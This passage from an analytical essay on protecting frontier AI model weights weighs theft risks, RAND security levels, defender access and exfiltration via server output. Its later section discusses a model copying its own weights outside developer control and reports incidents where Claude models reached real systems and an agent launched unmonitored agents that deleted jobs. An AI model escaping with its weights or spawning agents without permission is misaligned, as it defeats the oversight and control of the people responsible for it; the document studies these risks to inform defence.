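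If each site that holds the weights has a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes them, the chance of at least one such breach in a year is about 3% with three sites and nearly 10% with ten. Confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even while a program uses it, could reduce the risk at each site. RAND's experts strongly favoured it, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for a service of this kind.

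Extra servers also make it easier to get the weights out. Suppose hardware limits each server's output to the 10,000 tokens a second it sends customers, or about 40 kilobytes of text. A thief who took over one server's entire output would need about 304 days to extract the invented 1.05-terabyte model from earlier. With 100 servers, each sending a different part, he would need about three days. The developer would probably notice if 100 servers stopped answering customers, but a thief who used only part of their output would be harder to spot. Some of RAND's experts considered such output limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would both fail and severely disrupt legitimate work.

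Some attacks on the weights start from an ordinary account. RAND lists requests that trick a server into running an attacker's code, and methods for working out a model's weights from its answers. A vetted defender should be less likely than an anonymous customer to try these attacks, although someone who takes over the defender's account might.

In its August report, Anthropic also described unauthorized use of Mythos Preview, apparently the same incident Bloomberg had reported in April. Contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which worked for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and says nobody reached the weights.

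How much exposure defenders add therefore depends on where the weights are already stored. Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5. Once servers around the world run Fable 5, giving a few hundred organizations access to Mythos 5 adds little exposure. But the public had no access to Mythos Preview when Glasswing began, so some of the servers that held its weights may have held them only to serve the partners.

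Developers also make weight theft more attractive when they close easier routes to the same capability. Anthropic acknowledges this in its risk report, citing tighter customer checks and its defences against distillation. To test those defences, it trained base models on transcripts from its own service. The models learned clearly less about cyber tasks when the transcripts contained summaries instead of Claude's fuller reasoning. Anthropic says the defences are "not yet highly robust".

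### Models that help guard their own weights

The same models can make weights harder to steal. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it uses its most advanced models in its own defences. This fits RAND's recommendations, which include a security team that can find zero-days at SL4 and an active search for critical flaws at SL5. In 2024 that work required rare experts, but a developer can now have its own model search the software around the weights before giving anyone else access to the model.

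Outside defenders also help protect the weights, because a developer's servers run operating systems, browsers and network tools that many others use. A fix to the Linux kernel, for example, can close a route to the weights if the developer installs it. Defender access then improves weight security instead of replacing it.

However, software flaws are only one way to steal the weights. RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine categories, including bribery, extortion, tampered equipment and physical break-ins. It warns that stronger protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A model may spot unusual behaviour by an employee bribed by a spy agency, but it can't remove the risk of bribery by fixing code.

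Attackers benefit from better models too. Anthropic expects model capabilities to improve faster than defences, making its adversaries harder to stop. A thief could also use a stolen model to attack another developer, or to try to steal the same developer's next model. AISI's Zero Energy results suggest such attacks are possible, although real AI developers, unlike that simulated company, have people on duty to respond to alarms.

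### Harms that patching does not prevent

Even some of the harm from hacking has little to do with unpatched flaws. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) argued that the greater danger is that AI lets attackers carry out every stage of an operation faster and with fewer people, though commentators focus on AI writing exploits at scale. A thief's copy of a model could help attack a network with no unpatched flaws by writing convincing messages to employees or sorting through stolen files.

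Repairs to software also don't reduce the risk of biological misuse. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, the same September report describes a request that Anthropic's systems blocked. The user wanted help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The research could have contributed to vaccines, as Anthropic noted, but it was planned for a military research institute. A stolen copy of the model, retrained to comply with such requests, would have helped with the application.

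Anthropic's hosted safeguards have also failed in this area. From May 2025 until April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges between its models and roughly 50,000 people whom outside vendors had hired to give feedback on the models. The setting that switched off the classifiers also stopped them from recording anything suspicious. But Anthropic had kept transcripts and could search them afterwards. It flagged 62 transcripts outside authorized testing and found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If the exchanges had taken place on a stolen copy, Anthropic would have had no transcripts to search.

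A rival might want a model for AI research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic sees models getting better at automated research, which others could misuse. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, an internal model. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He estimates that Model 2 was only about a month ahead on Anthropic's general measure of capability, though he suspects this is too low.

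Arnold worries that China could reach advanced general AI before the United States by stealing American research. He cites a long record of Chinese theft of intellectual property, which makes an attempt plausible but doesn't show how much a stolen model would speed up a rival's work. Giving defenders access does almost nothing to reduce this risk, because no outside defender will use Model 2 and a rival laboratory could benefit from stealing it even if all software were patched.

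The model might also copy its own weights to machines outside the developer's control. In its August report, Anthropic considers this as one of eight routes to catastrophe and rates the overall risk from misaligned models as low. Thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from escaping this way.

There is no public evidence that a frontier model has escaped with its weights, but some incidents show why developers should prepare for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for tests, got into real computer systems. A configuration mistake at an outside company had left the models connected to the internet. In another incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led it to start other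 agents without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many jobs.

Limits on outgoing data and approval by two people would hinder an escaping model as well as a human thief, so a developer would need many of the SL3 measures even if defenders had fixed every software flaw the model could find.

### Three facts that change the required level

The step from SL3 to SL4 mostly adds protection against states. If we consider only hacking, defender access weakens the case for that step more than the case for SL3, because capable states need a stolen copy less than criminals do. But a state could run far more copies at once, and it is also the most likely to steal a model useful for AI research. SL4 is worth pursuing for such a model however well defenders patch their software.

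How much weight security is still needed depends on the share of flaws defenders have repaired and how far attackers' other tools lag behind the model. As in the earlier examples, both factors make the strongest protection most valuable around the model's launch.

The third fact is how many developers have the capability. If only one does, whether anyone can steal it depends on that developer's security. Suppose instead that three developers have equally capable models, each with a 10% chance of theft per year. The chance that a thief gets at least one is about 27%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, the overall chance falls only to about 21%, and perhaps by less if thieves turn to the other two. If all three cut their risk to 2%, it falls to about 6%. This supports Neuberger's view that governments should require better security, because one company acting alone can't protect a capability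 that others also have.

The levels below are judgements about hacking alone. They assume that every closed frontier model needs at least SL3 for the other reasons.

| Fact | When SL3 would be enough | When more is worth the cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws repaired | Users have installed repairs for nearly every flaw the model can find | Many serious flaws remain open: SL4, especially around launch | Known patches for 12% of the flaws reported from Anthropic's open-source scan; installation largely unmeasured |
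| Lag of attackers' other tools | An equally good open-weight model is available or only weeks away | The lag is several months or more: SL4 until attackers catch up | About 4 to 7 months in AISI's tests, possibly longer for difficult exploits |
| How exclusive the capability is | Attackers can get the same capability from less protected models, so one developer's extra security achieves little | One developer has it, or several agree to protect it equally well: SL4, and SL5 for the most dangerous models once it is possible | OpenAI and Anthropic both offer strong cyber models to vetted defenders; unreleased models and unpublished encryption discoveries are more exclusive |
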